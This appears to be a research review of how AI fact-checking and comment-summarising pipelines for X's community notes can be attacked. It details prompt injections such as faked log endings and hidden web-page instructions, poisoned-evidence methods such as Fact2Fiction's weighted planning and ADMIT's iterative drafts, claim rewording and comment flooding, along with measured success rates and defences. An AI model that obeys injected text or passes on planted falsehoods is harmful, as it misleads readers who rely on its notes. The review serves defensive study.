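The faked-structure injection imitated the end of the log, then added a final verdict that the entry was harmless. Without defences, it changed about 115 of the 120 summaries (96%). The encoded-looking injections never worked, so extra text in a log was not enough by itself to make GPT-4o-mini overlook an attack. The margin of error for the main figures is about seven to nine percentage points, so the fall from 96% to 38% is far too large to be chance, but the gap between the last two conditions is less certain.

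When the model had to choose a label instead of writing a summary, the same faked structure succeeded only 17% of the time without defences. A label requires a definite answer to the main question. A summary also requires the model to choose which facts to include and how firmly to state them, and an injection can affect each choice. False authority was the strongest technique for labels, with a 68% success rate.

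Commands to ignore earlier instructions had worked well on small models in 2024 but had little effect here. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated model from earlier published findings. It predicted that such commands would succeed 92% of the time in the undefended labelling task, but the actual rate was 0%. A system that has passed a test based on this well-known wording may therefore still be vulnerable to less familiar wording.

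Commenotes most resembles the condition with no defence, because its prompt doesn't warn the model that comments are untrusted. But GPT-4o-mini was given one log entry at a time, with no honest entries beside it, which is much like a single planted comment on a quiet post. On a post with 20 honest corrections, the model would have other material to use, and the low success of handwritten attacks among many reviews suggests that an attack would succeed less often. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model, and the logs were synthetic.

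### Hidden instructions in web pages

For *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) made 282 web pages, half of them clean and half with an instruction hidden in the code, where human readers could not see it. They gave Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B IT both the code and the visible text of the pages and asked for one-paragraph summaries. They read the summaries to see whether the instructions had worked.

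Hidden instructions worked on 41 of 140 pages with Llama 4 Scout (29.3%) and on 22 of 140 with Gemma (15.7%). Four of the eight hiding places produced all the successes. Descriptions in the page's header accounted for 17 successes with Llama and six with Gemma, comments in the code for 12 and seven, fully transparent text for 10 and nine, and hidden scripts for two and none. Instructions in image descriptions, labels for screen readers, encoded attributes and one other kind of hidden block never worked. Each page used one method, picked at random, so the methods may not have appeared equally often and these counts are not success rates.

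They also measured how similar in meaning the summaries of the clean and injected pages were. The average was 0.698 for Llama and 0.695 for Gemma, almost the same, although the instructions worked nearly twice as often on Llama. Without a comparison between two summaries of the same clean page, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the injections, so the manual check is better evidence.

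Most of these hiding places do not exist in a comment, because a reply on X is plain text and its author cannot add code to the page. Of the study's methods, transparent text is the closest to invisible characters, and it was one of the more successful. The study is more relevant to systems that open links, such as X's own Community Writer, which reads web pages while it researches a post. A page's owner controls all of its code.

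### Why an omission is harder to notice

In one of Verma and Yadav's examples, the hidden instruction told the model to write like a pirate, and its summary of a page of customer reviews began with a nautical greeting. Readers can tell that such a summary is wrong without seeing the original page, but a missing fact leaves no such sign in the text.

Suppose a post says that a bridge collapsed yesterday and shows a photograph. Commenters reply that the picture comes from a demolition in 2007 and that the city says the bridge is open. If an injection works as the faked log endings did, the note might say only that the date of the photograph is unclear. That sentence is neutral, relevant and, in a weak sense, true. A reader would have to look through the replies to learn that the note left out the decisive evidence.

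Even an honest short note can keep less than a tenth of what the model read. A note of 280 characters has about 70 tokens, while 24 comments of average length have about 770 and a full sample of 300 comments has about 9,700. An automatic check for missing information would therefore flag almost every note unless it could identify which facts mattered.

Software that checks for signs of a hijack has the same difficulty. In the undefended test with faked structure, Pandey and Bhujang counted no explicit "benign" labels in the summaries, although 96% of the summaries had failed. They conclude that a monitor looking only for such labels would miss nearly every successful injection. Explicit labels may be less rare than this count suggests, because the one example summary they print does call the entry benign. They do not say how many summaries left out the attack and how many only played it down.

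### Results on newer models

Newer models from the large developers resist blunt commands much better. Watson and colleagues had five models write industrial documents, such as safety summaries and inspection reports, from source files containing planted instructions. The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials, but the rate varied widely by model. It was between 83.8% and 89.7% for the three small open-weight models, from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, and 55.8% for GPT-4o. It was 10.7% for the newest model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet that the paper calls 4.6 in one place and 5 in another.

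The success rate depended heavily on the type of instruction, even for the best model. Instructions to override the task never worked on Claude Sonnet and worked in 30% of trials on GPT-4o. Instructions to leave out information worked in 5% of trials on Claude Sonnet. Instructions to replace a true value with a false one worked in 45% of trials on Claude Sonnet and in every trial on GPT-4o.

Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction resembles an ordinary request, since users often tell a model that a figure is wrong and needs changing. The resemblance is closer in a comment thread, where every honest fact-checking comment claims that something in the post is wrong. Distrusting all such comments could protect the model, but it would also prevent the model from using them to write notes.

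Instructions also succeeded less often inside the source document (57.0%) than at the end of the prompt (73.2%). Comments in Commenotes are closer to instructions inside the source document.

Claude Sonnet sometimes reported the attack in the document it was writing. In one procurement file, it noted an embedded instruction to change a price and said that it had used the real figure, $11,040. In another, it flagged a suspicious confidential passage but repeated the secret reference number in doing so. A community note has no separate field for such warnings, and putting one in the text might make the note useless to readers. An attacker who only wanted to prevent a correction would then have succeeded.

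Ye and colleagues tested OpenAI models as agents, programs that can take actions as well as write. Each agent had to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send a private file to an outside server. Ordinary injections succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Injections that included fabricated reasoning in the model's own style succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts on every model tested. A model may refuse to send a private file because it recognises a familiar kind of theft. A request to describe a photograph's date as unclear does not look dangerous, so the low success rates for ordinary injections do not guarantee that requests for slanted notes would also rarely succeed.

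Fixed sets of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. Ye and colleagues cite research by Nasr and colleagues in which human testers, who could change their wording after each failure, regularly reached 100% success against models with nearly perfect scores on standard safety tests. Someone attacking a comment-to-note pipeline could privately revise a comment in the same way, using the published prompt, if the summarising model was available to the public. None of these injection experiments included Grok, the model behind X's own AI-written notes.

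## Can false evidence mislead a fact-checker without any instruction?

A comment can spoil a note without giving the model any instructions. In a content attack, the comment misleads the model with false or slanted information. For example, if a reply says that a photograph taken yesterday dates from 2007, a summarising model that accepts the reply will put the wrong year in the note. Software that searches comments for hidden commands would not detect this.

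In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that this makes false information a security problem for language models. He compares two messages that an AI agent might find on a website while shopping for airline tickets. Both offer tickets for £100, but the first tells the agent to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones, while the second promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. A detector could recognise the command in the first message, but the second contains only a statement, which is an attack only if the seller is lying.

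The wording of the refund offer doesn't show whether it is true. Schlichtkrull cites research in which human experts detected deception no better than chance, and other work showing that language models can imitate the style of truthful text. Blocking all persuasive text would not help, because a model that looks things up has to change its answer when it finds good evidence. A comment-to-note pipeline depends on this even more than a shopping agent does, because its purpose is to let comments change what the model writes.

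Commands and information are harder to tell apart in practice. A detector might catch requests to replace a true figure with a false one, like those in Watson and colleagues' tests, but an attacker could instead state the false figure as a correction.

Schlichtkrull tested 19 language models on 60 invented scenarios about finance, healthcare, law, charity, politics and useless products. In each scenario, a search had returned a misleading document, and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. On average, the models included 88.6% of the documents. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, including 61.7%, and the worst model included 98.3%. The models included 99.5% of the documents about fake charities. Larger models did not reliably do better. Llama 3.1 8B included 78.3% of the documents, while the much larger 405B version included 95.0%.

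The models had a single document and no contrary evidence, so the test measured how readily they accept a lone source. That resembles a planted comment on a post with few other comments. The test doesn't show whether the models would accept a false comment when honest ones contradict it.

### Fact-checking as the defence

Schlichtkrull proposes automated fact-checking as the remedy. An agent would choose the claims most worth checking, search for evidence about them, investigate who made them, decide what to believe and explain the decision to the user. To estimate the benefit, he gave the models a sentence refuting each document, a critical description of its source, or both. The table shows how many misleading documents five of the models still passed on.

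| Model | No protection | Refutation | Source description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 3 | 91.7% | 46.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

The source description helped all 19 models more than the refutation did. The published Commenotes prompt includes the text of the comments but nothing about who wrote them, so its summarising model could not judge them by their source.

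Schlichtkrull prepared the refutations knowing that the documents were misleading, so these figures show how models respond to a correct fact-check. An automatic system would often fail to supply one. He notes that the best systems judge only 60–65% of real-world claims correctly. If GPT-4.1 received a correct refutation that often and no help the rest of the time, then by a rough calculation it would pass on 61–63% of the misleading documents, compared with 45% in the experiment. The share could be higher if the checker wrongly endorsed some of them. Every document in the test was an attack, so the experiment also did not measure how often a mistaken warning would make a model reject a true document.

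If a second fact-checker verified the comments before the summarising model read them, the attacker could try to mislead that one too. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that attackers might plant false data in the sources that fact-checking systems consult. In that case, checking comments against the web would move the attack from the thread to the web.

This regress can end, though, at evidence the attacker cannot write or alter, such as official statistics or a fact-check that an established organisation published before the attack. Schlichtkrull recommends databases of earlier fact-checks for this reason, since false claims often come back. A second check is therefore worth having if its sources are harder to corrupt than a reply thread. It would help least with breaking news, when replies appear within minutes and reliable sources have not yet published. Schlichtkrull sees the same weakness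 in charity fraud after disasters, because people want to donate before good evidence exists.

### Fact2Fiction and published justifications

Experiments with poisoned evidence, in which researchers plant false passages where a fact-checking system will retrieve them, can help show how hard it is to corrupt the second checker. The idea is older than current language models. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), counts 13 attacks on evidence. One of them, from 2022, used a generator of fake articles and reduced accuracy further with each batch it added.

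Newer research systems such as DEFAME and InFact are harder to fool because they divide a claim into narrower questions, look for evidence on each and combine the answers, instead of searching for the whole claim at once. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker could plant a statement in which friends of Connery confirm that he wrote it. But the system may also search for who first published the story, which the planted statement doesn't cover. That search leads to Scoopertino, a satirical website about Apple, and the system rejects the claim.

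Fact2Fiction, the attack that He and colleagues designed, prepares false evidence for each of these narrower questions. It first asks the target system to check the claim and records the verdict and justification. A language model called the planner then divides the claim into as many as ten sub-questions and writes a false answer to each, using the justification to identify which reasoning to contradict.

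One of the paper's examples is the claim that a new food law in New Zealand bans gardening. The system rejects it on the grounds that the law puts minor limits on community gardens and leaves personal gardening alone. A crude lie would be that the law restricts gardening. The targeted lie is that strict registration rules for sharing and trading food severely limit both community and personal gardening, which contradicts the system's specific reason for rejecting the claim.

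The planner also decides how many passages each sub-question should get. It scores each one from 0 to 10 according to its importance in the justification, and divides the total budget of m passages in proportion:

mₖ = m × wₖ / Σ w

Here wₖ is the score of sub-question k, and the result is rounded to a whole number. With eight passages and scores of 10, 4 and 2, the sub-questions would get five, two and one passages. Finally, the planner predicts what the system will search for, and a second model writes passages of at most 30 words. Each passage begins with one of the predicted searches so that the system is more likely to find it.

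He and colleagues tested this on real claims from professional fact-checkers, using only claims the systems had judged correctly before the attack. That left 269 claims for DEFAME and 274 for InFact, each with a collection of about 823 honest passages from the web. An attack succeeded if it reversed the verdict. For comparison, they also planted passages with a plain instruction to return the attacker's verdict.

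| Planted passages per claim | DEFAME, false evidence | DEFAME, instruction | InFact, false evidence | InFact, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 8) | 42.4% | 19.3% | 46.0% | 16.1% |
| 2% (about 16) | 52.0% | 21.6% | 54.5% | 16.1% |
| 4% (about 33) | 58.4% | 22.3% | 56.6% | 12.8% |
| 8% (about 66) | 63.6% | 21.2% | 59.9% | 13.9% |

False evidence was much more effective than the instruction, which worked hardly better than planting text that merely asserted or denied the claim. However, the instruction was crude, and the systems retrieved it less often. He and colleagues did not try the faked endings or optimised text that make injections stronger.

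An attacker can prevent a correction without reversing the verdict. If answers such as "not enough evidence" also count as failures, eight planted passages misled DEFAME on 55.8% of the claims and InFact on 65.3%. The planted passages made up about 65% of what DEFAME retrieved but only 25% of what InFact retrieved, so InFact was misled even though genuine passages outnumbered them.

The published justifications helped the attack mainly by showing which sub-questions to concentrate on. When the planner divided the eight passages equally among the sub-questions, the attack's success rate fell from 42.4% to 34.6% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 33.6% on InFact. When it kept the weighting but wrote its false answers without the justification, the rate fell by less than three points. With 66 passages, the weighting hardly mattered because there were enough to cover every sub-question.

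The main results come from systems running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. With eight passages, the attack on DEFAME succeeded less often when DEFAME ran on a stronger model, at 24.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 25.5% on DeepSeek-V3. With 66 passages, the success rate was about 46% on both. Using a stronger model to write the false evidence made the attack more successful. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote it, eight passages reversed 50.9% of DEFAME's verdicts on GPT-4o-mini.

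He and colleagues tried three defences against eight planted passages. Rewording the claim before checking it reduced the attack's success rate to 39.4% on both systems. A filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, looked unpromising because false and honest passages had similar scores. The third defence sorted the retrieved passages into two groups by meaning and discarded groups whose passages were very similar, assuming that passages from one attacker resemble each other. It reduced the success rate to 26.0% on DEFAME and 26.6% on InFact.

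The grouping filter stopped about two in five of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, although He and colleagues describe current defences as ineffective. They do not report how many honest passages the filter discarded. In a comment thread, it might remove the best corrections, because honest people who notice the same error also tend to make similar points.

### ADMIT and credible counter-evidence

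Fact2Fiction uses the target's explanation to identify what it has to overcome. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has no such explanation and can plant only one to five passages per claim. The attack first searches the web for evidence against the verdict the attacker wants. It then gives some of this evidence and a draft of the false passage to a fact-checking model the attacker controls. If the model still returns the correct verdict, the attack revises the draft and tries again, up to 50 times.

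One test claim was that the capital of the Netherlands is not Amsterdam. Drafts of false evidence that flatly denied Amsterdam's status failed, as did drafts that discussed historical reforms or made pseudo-legal arguments. The draft that worked accepted that Amsterdam is the constitutional capital but described The Hague, where the government sits, as the de facto capital. Most of that draft was true, which made it hard to refute and let the model agree with the honest evidence while still returning the wrong verdict.

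Wu and colleagues used 100 claims from each of four collections covering general knowledge, science, climate and health. The system read the ten passages that best matched each claim. At most five of these were planted, so at least half were genuine. The table shows the average success rate across the four collections, again beside the rate for a plain instruction to the model.

| Fact-checking model | Instruction, 1 passage | Instruction, 5 passages | False evidence, 1 passage | False evidence, 5 passages |
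|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 25% | 53% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 8% | 38% | 68% |
| o1-mini | 18% | 14% | 48% | 63% |

Planting the instruction more often made it less effective on all three models, while planting more false evidence made the attack more effective. The attack refined its passages using only GPT-4o, but they also worked on other models. When five of the ten passages were planted, the average success rate across 11 models was 75%. The attack also succeeded 88% to 94% of the time against an agent that wrote its own searches and could repeat them. That agent read only five passages per search, so the planted ones could replace all the honest evidence.

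Knowing the counter-evidence helped the attacker a great deal. When Wu and colleagues removed both the web evidence and the practice fact-checker from the attack, its success against o1-mini on general knowledge fell by about 32 points, although the system still retrieved the passages.

The attack succeeded less often when a model had good grounds for its verdict. On general-knowledge claims that GPT-4o judged correctly both from memory and from honest evidence, five planted passages succeeded 52% of the time. On claims where it had found too little information either way, they succeeded 98% of the time. Posts about events from the past hour are more like the second group, because a model has no memory of the event and may find little about it.

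Some models also recognised a weak source. For a claim that the sea level around Tuvalu is not rising, Wu and colleagues planted a passage about a supposed leaked ministry report. Llama 3.3 70B accepted it. GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned the report but followed the genuine evidence.

One of the defences Wu and colleagues tested raised the attack's success rate by 21.3 points on average. The fact-checker judged each of the ten passages separately and took a majority vote. They suggest that a single honest passage often covers only part of a claim and so produces a vote of "not enough information", whereas each planted passage was written to settle the question. Comments have the same weakness, because one person may point out that the weather in a video is wrong and another that the street signs are foreign, and neither reply proves much alone. Voting on groups of passages reduced the attack's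 success but did not prevent it, and neither did a method that also asked the model what it already knew and then chose the most confident group.

Wu and colleagues' results also support Schlichtkrull's claim that wording does not reveal whether information is false. A fake-news classifier flagged only 53 of 2,000 planted passages and 2 of 2,000 honest ones. The researchers then ran 15 detectors that look for unusual text on an equal mix of planted and honest passages. The best detector was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of these tests used a passage's publisher, author or date, which real fact-checkers consider.

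Writing five passages with GPT-4o cost between $0.40 and $0.70 per claim, including failed drafts. Most models wrote them without refusing, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused between 7% and 23% of the requests, depending on the subject.

### Rewording the claim

An attacker can also change how the claim is written without altering the evidence. In a comment-to-note pipeline, mainly the post's author can do this.

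Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, had a language model rewrite claims with 15 persuasion techniques from propaganda research, such as slogans, repetition and appeals to popularity. They tested the attack on RoBERTa, a small text classifier much less capable than a current language model. On one set of claims, RoBERTa was right 94.3% of the time when it had the correct evidence. A randomly chosen technique reduced its accuracy to 76.4%, and an attacker who could try all 15 and keep the most damaging reduced it to 16.4%.

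Making claims vaguer was the most effective way to get false ones accepted. Changing "50 days" to "approximately one and a half months" leaves less for the evidence to contradict and fewer exact words to search for. Random rewording, however, mostly caused true claims to be rejected. With correct evidence available, it made RoBERTa reject 39% of the true claims and accept 7% of the false ones. This kind of attack might be better at discrediting accurate statements than at protecting false ones, at least against a classifier of this type.

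Systems that search the web with a language model are harder to mislead by rewording, but it still works on some claims. The attack in *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds irrelevant background, double negatives and indirect references, such as describing a person instead of naming them. It tests each version on a substitute fact-checker before using it on the target. On 1,642 claims, it succeeded 19.5% of the time against the fact-checker HiSS, 18.8% against LEMMA and 31.4% against DEFAME, whose accuracy fell from 78.7% to 53.7%. Misspellings and lookalike letters succeeded at most 12.1% of the time. Ou and colleagues suggest training models on such claims and checking the searches they produce, but did not test either defence.

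Bethany, Choo and colleagues showed in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (April 2026) that an attacker can mislead a fact-checker with very little feedback. Their program received only the target's verdict of true or false and had ten attempts per claim. On 500 political statements, it succeeded 20.0% of the time against Perplexity's search-based model, 30.4% against a research system called ICL and 40.3% against another called Verifact.

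The success rate was 97.0% on ClaimBuster, an older system that looks for matching words. This figure is weak evidence about modern fact-checkers because ClaimBuster often found no match for a reworded claim and answered that it had too little information. Bethany and colleagues counted that as a wrong answer.

Their successful rewrites were longer than the originals, harder to read and full of words such as "reportedly" and "might". They therefore tried a defence in which GPT-4o simplified each claim before it reached the fact-checker. The attack's success rate fell to 10.4% on Perplexity, 10.6% on ICL, 20.8% on Verifact and 58.3% on ClaimBuster. They do not describe a test in which the attacker knew about the simplifier and adapted to it.

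A similar step could make a vague post easier to compare with the comments under it. It would not correct a false comment that is already in plain language, since simplifying "the photograph dates from 2007" leaves the error in place.

### From databases to comment threads

Wu et al. and He et al. put their passages directly into stored document collections. On the open web, an attacker would also have to publish the pages and get a search engine to rank them highly. Commenting avoids both steps. On most posts, Commenotes reads whatever comments pass its filter, so a planted comment needs to look like an objection but does not need to match a search.

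The 280-character limit on replies is a minor obstacle. Fact2Fiction's passages have at most 30 words, or about 180 characters, so they fit easily. ADMIT's passages can have 50 words and might need trimming.

An attacker could also adapt ADMIT's method of practising against the honest evidence, here the other replies. The attacker could run the published prompt on the real thread, see which honest correction ends up in the note, and write a comment that answers it. This would serve the same purpose as Fact2Fiction's use of justifications, but Commenotes collects only two hours of comments, so the attacker would have to finish within that time.

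Fact2Fiction and ADMIT can plant evidence that a false claim is true, but a comment defending a false post has to look like a correction to pass the filter. ADMIT's passage about Amsterdam, which concedes a true point but keeps the false conclusion, suggests how a language model could write such a comment.

The summarising model also has a different task from the systems in these experiments, which could answer that the evidence was insufficient and sometimes did so when planted and genuine passages conflicted. The Commenotes prompt does not offer that choice, so conflicting comments might still produce a note, though possibly a vague one. However, a note can include a false detail and still correct the post's main error, so the rate of reversed verdicts is not a direct measure of the rate of bad notes.

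Genuine evidence is usually weaker in a comment thread than in these studies. DEFAME and InFact had hundreds of web passages for each claim, and ADMIT had to compete with Wikipedia articles and scientific abstracts. Under a post, a planted comment may compete only with a few short replies, most without a link to a source. The number of planted comments also matters, but even one or two well-written ones could be the most complete account of the facts that the model reads.

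Other users can challenge a planted comment, unlike a passage in a database. But Zhang and colleagues studied only direct comments on posts, so a reply rebutting the planted comment would probably not reach the summarising model.

X's Community Writer is closer to the systems in these experiments because it does its own research. The only Grok model Schlichtkrull tested was Grok 3, which is older than the models the Community Writer uses, and neither Wu and colleagues nor He and colleagues attacked any Grok model. To mislead the Community Writer with poisoned evidence, an attacker would need a page that ranks well in a web search or a post that appears when the Community Writer searches X.

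## What does flooding a thread do to the result?

One persuasive false comment may be enough to change the result on a quiet post, but an attacker may need many comments on a busier one. Flooding can then change the result in four ways. It can make the attacker's view the majority view, which then appears in the model's summary. It can repeat a claim until the claim looks corroborated. It can crowd honest comments out of the limited sample given to the model. It can also push a post into the queue for checking, or keep it out, before any note exists.

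These effects require very different numbers of planted comments. Making a claim look corroborated might take only three, judging by experiments with news reports. By the earlier estimate, about 27 would match the number of honest fact-checking comments on an average post. Crowding out honest comments takes far more. About 50 genuine comments on such a post would pass the Commenotes filter, including those it passes by mistake, which leaves room for 250 more in the sample of 300. If 90% of planted comments passed the filter, the attacker would have to post about 280 before any honest comment was left out of the sample.

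### Which posts get checked

Zhang and colleagues now recommend using fact-checking comments to decide which posts to review first. The queue could rank posts by the number of these comments or by their share of all comments. In either case, false objections would move an accurate post up the queue.

Keeping a false post out of the queue is harder. Comments that praise the post can reduce the share of fact-checking comments but not their number. On the average post in Commenotes, doubling the thread with praise would halve the true share from 8.7% to 4.3%. But the filter also passes about 11% of comments that aren't fact-checks. If it passed praise at the same rate, the measured share would fall only from about 18% to 15%, and the number of comments passing the filter would rise by about 30. In a queue ranked by that number, the flood would draw attention to the post the attacker wanted to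 protect.

An attacker could instead delay the review of a false post by flooding accurate posts with comments to push them above it in the queue. If reviewers could check 50 posts a day, flooding 25 accurate posts might take up half their time.

X's pilot rules for requesting notes required more requests to alert the top writers when a post had more views. Bots could therefore make it harder for users to alert those writers to a false post by inflating its view count, if X counted the bots' views.

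### Planted comments and fake-news detectors

Much of the research on planted comments concerns detectors, programs that label a news item or post as real or fake. Some detectors read the comments because readers' reactions can help expose a false story. *Can Large Language Models Detect Rumors on Social Media?* (2024) describes prompting a language model to look for rebuttals and conflicts in the comments. In one example, the model assessed a report that Jay-Z and Beyoncé wanted to buy the rights to the Confederate flag. It cited replies such as "lies!!", none of which gave a reason, and added that comments alone might not settle the matter. It then correctly labelled the story fake.

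In *MALCOM*, Le, Wang and Lee (2020) introduced the first attack designed to exploit this use of comments. They trained a text generator to write comments that looked genuine, fitted the article's headline and moved a detector towards a chosen label. They tested it on celebrity news and on posts about breaking events. When an article had no other comments, comments written against one detector also succeeded against five others 76% to 96% of the time. When there were up to 20 genuine comments, planting four comments for every ten genuine ones kept the success rate against the original detector at 80% or more.

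Le and colleagues also put a filter in front of the detectors to remove misspelled and irrelevant comments, and their attack withstood it better than rival methods. The spelling check alone removed about a third of the genuine comments they tested, so a stricter version would have removed much of the genuine evidence the detector uses.

Later attacks manipulated other signs of public reaction, as in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (2023), or used no generated text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Koren, Underwood and colleagues took real comments from articles with the opposite label. They measured how much each comment had shifted a detector's confidence about its original article, then added one of the influential ones to the target article. This matched or beat MALCOM in nearly every case. Using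 real comments also avoids checks for generated text, which could identify synthetic comments with 99% accuracy.

A flood on X could reuse genuine corrections in the same way. A reply saying that a video dates from 2019 may be false when copied from the original post to another. The filter stage would still classify it as a fact-check, because a person wrote it as one.

### The evidence pollution study

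*On the Risk of Evidence Pollution for Malicious Social Text Detection* (Wan, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of ways to tamper with comments. It tested 13 methods on seven detectors, using ten datasets about fake news, rumours, hate speech and sarcasm. Two methods, deleting half the comments and copying one comment five times, needed no language model. The others used Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, to reword existing comments (four methods) or write new ones (seven methods).

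The four methods closest to flooding are copying a comment, writing comments that create an echo chamber, diluting criticism by making a malicious post look normal, and amplifying the post so that it spreads. The table shows each detector's relative loss of accuracy, averaged over the ten datasets, so a 10% loss would take a detector from 80% to 72%.

| Detector | One comment copied | Echo chamber | Dilution | Amplification |
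|---|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | 10.1% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| HYPHEN | 8.1% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| GET | 2.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| BERT | 6.3% | 8.1% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| DeBERTa | 6.2% | 8.0% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Mistral | 0.7% | gained 2.8% | gained 1.0% | gained 1.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

The first three detectors are specialised models that combine a post with evidence such as comments, and the next two are general text classifiers trained for the task. Copying one comment hurt dEFEND and GET about as much as new comments did, and hurt HYPHEN more, so an attacker would not have needed a language model to damage these three.

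The headline loss of 14.4% is the relative drop in macro-F1, a score that gives each class equal weight, when dEFEND was given comments that Mistral-7B wrote in the role of the post's author. Accuracy fell by 11.4% in the same test. Combining methods reduced BERT's accuracy by up to 21.8%.

BERT's accuracy was on average only 0.8% higher, in relative terms, with the original comments than without any, while each of the four flooding-like methods lowered it by 6% to 9%. For a detector like this, ignoring the comments would have been safer under attack and almost as accurate the rest of the time. A comment-to-note pipeline can't ignore the comments, because they are its only evidence.

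Wan and colleagues tried three defences:

- **Detecting machine-written comments.** A detector trained on examples of the same kind separated them from human comments almost perfectly, but it did much worse on kinds it had not seen. Two detectors that needed no training struggled with such short texts. None of them addresses copies of a comment that a person wrote.
- **Splitting the comments into groups.** The detector judged each group separately, and a majority vote decided the label. This worked best against copied comments, where it improved dEFEND on eight of the ten datasets. In many other cases it reduced average performance, by up to 2.9 percentage points, and each extra group added to the cost.
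- **Retraining on corrected mistakes.** This was the most effective defence. In the best case, DeBERTa's F1 score on one rumour dataset improved by 36.9%. But it required experts to label new examples equal to about 6–7% of the original training data, and there was no clear way to tell when to stop.

Mistral and ChatGPT had low accuracy even with the original comments, so the table is weak evidence that language models resist polluted ones. With the original comments, ChatGPT was right on only 36.8% of the celebrity news items and 31.4% of one set of rumours.

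A better language model still performed much worse when posts came with misleading comments. *CogniDir* (Tong, Gong and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B on posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, with misleading comments written by three language models. Qwen's F1 score, which equals 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.831 to 0.282. On the same posts, dEFEND's score fell from 0.902 to 0.727.

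Tong and colleagues also varied the number of planted comments in tests of their own detector. Its error rate, which they report as attack success, rose from 14.5% with no planted comments to 28.7% with three, an increase of about 14 percentage points. The average rate was higher for emotional comments (28.3%) than for comments that distorted facts (20.6%). That order might reverse in Commenotes, because its filter checks for a reason or evidence and should reject emotional outbursts.

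Training on misleading comments raised the detector's F1 score on the attacked Weibo posts from 0.792 to 0.945. However, the training and test comments came from the same generators, and Tong and colleagues did not thoroughly test the detector on comments from other generators. Wei, Hu and colleagues compared published attacks with published defences in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (July 2026). They found defences against generated comments, but none aimed at attacks that reuse real comments or at long campaigns by coordinated accounts.

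These results have limited implications for Commenotes because they concern a detector's label rather than a written note. Wording that has nothing to do with the facts can change a detector's label. One of MALCOM's comments, under an article about the actress Renée Zellweger's career, asks why "we need to ruin this season". That comment contains no claim for a summarising model to put in a note. A note can also correctly call a post misleading but give a false reason, and a test of labels would count that as a success.

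### Does the model side with the majority?

Experiments where language models answer questions from conflicting passages are closer to note writing, because the model has to work out what the passages claim. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each question came with about nine web passages, which on average were split almost equally between yes and no. Four models read the passages, and their answers matched the majority of the passages on 68% to 73% of the questions.

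Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the majority 69% of the time, but the passages changed its answer on only 12.1% of the questions, so it must have agreed with the majority on at least 57% before reading them. The 69% figure is therefore weaker evidence of majority-following than it seems. On familiar subjects, a model's existing beliefs can explain much of the agreement.

The passages had more effect when they all supported the same answer. On a sample of 200 questions, Naphade gave the models up to ten passages that opposed their initial answers. The models changed their answers in 63% to 68% of cases when the passages were distinct, and in 70% to 76% when they were paraphrases of a single passage. All four models changed their answers more often with the paraphrases.

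Distinct passages worked faster at first. The answers that changed did so after an average of 1.3 to 1.5 distinct passages, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. Paraphrases became more effective than distinct passages only as the number of passages grew. An attacker who can post just one or two comments would do better with different evidence in each, while one with many accounts could reword a single claim.

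When the prompt began with one passage on each side, it took more added evidence to change the models' answers. With this balanced start, Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to distinct passages than to paraphrases, but smaller models sometimes still favoured the paraphrases. Honest comments in the prompt could therefore provide some protection even when they are a minority.

The order of the passages had a smaller effect. Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the passage supporting that answer came first. If comments are shuffled, an attacker who supplies 80% of them has an 80% chance of supplying the first.

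### When copies look like corroboration

Counting supporters is reasonable when they reached their conclusions independently. Ten people who each recognise the same street are better evidence than one, but ten copies of one person's guess are not. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether language models make this distinction. It gave four models false claims presented as reports from invented news outlets. The claims were about invented people, so the models could not rely on memory. The table shows how often the models judged the claims true.

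| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Ten identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The models almost never accepted the claims without a report. The two small models usually rejected a claim after one report but usually accepted it after three copies. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims after one report, so the copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more claims after three copies than after one report, but the difference could have been chance. When the copies were reworded, it accepted every claim.

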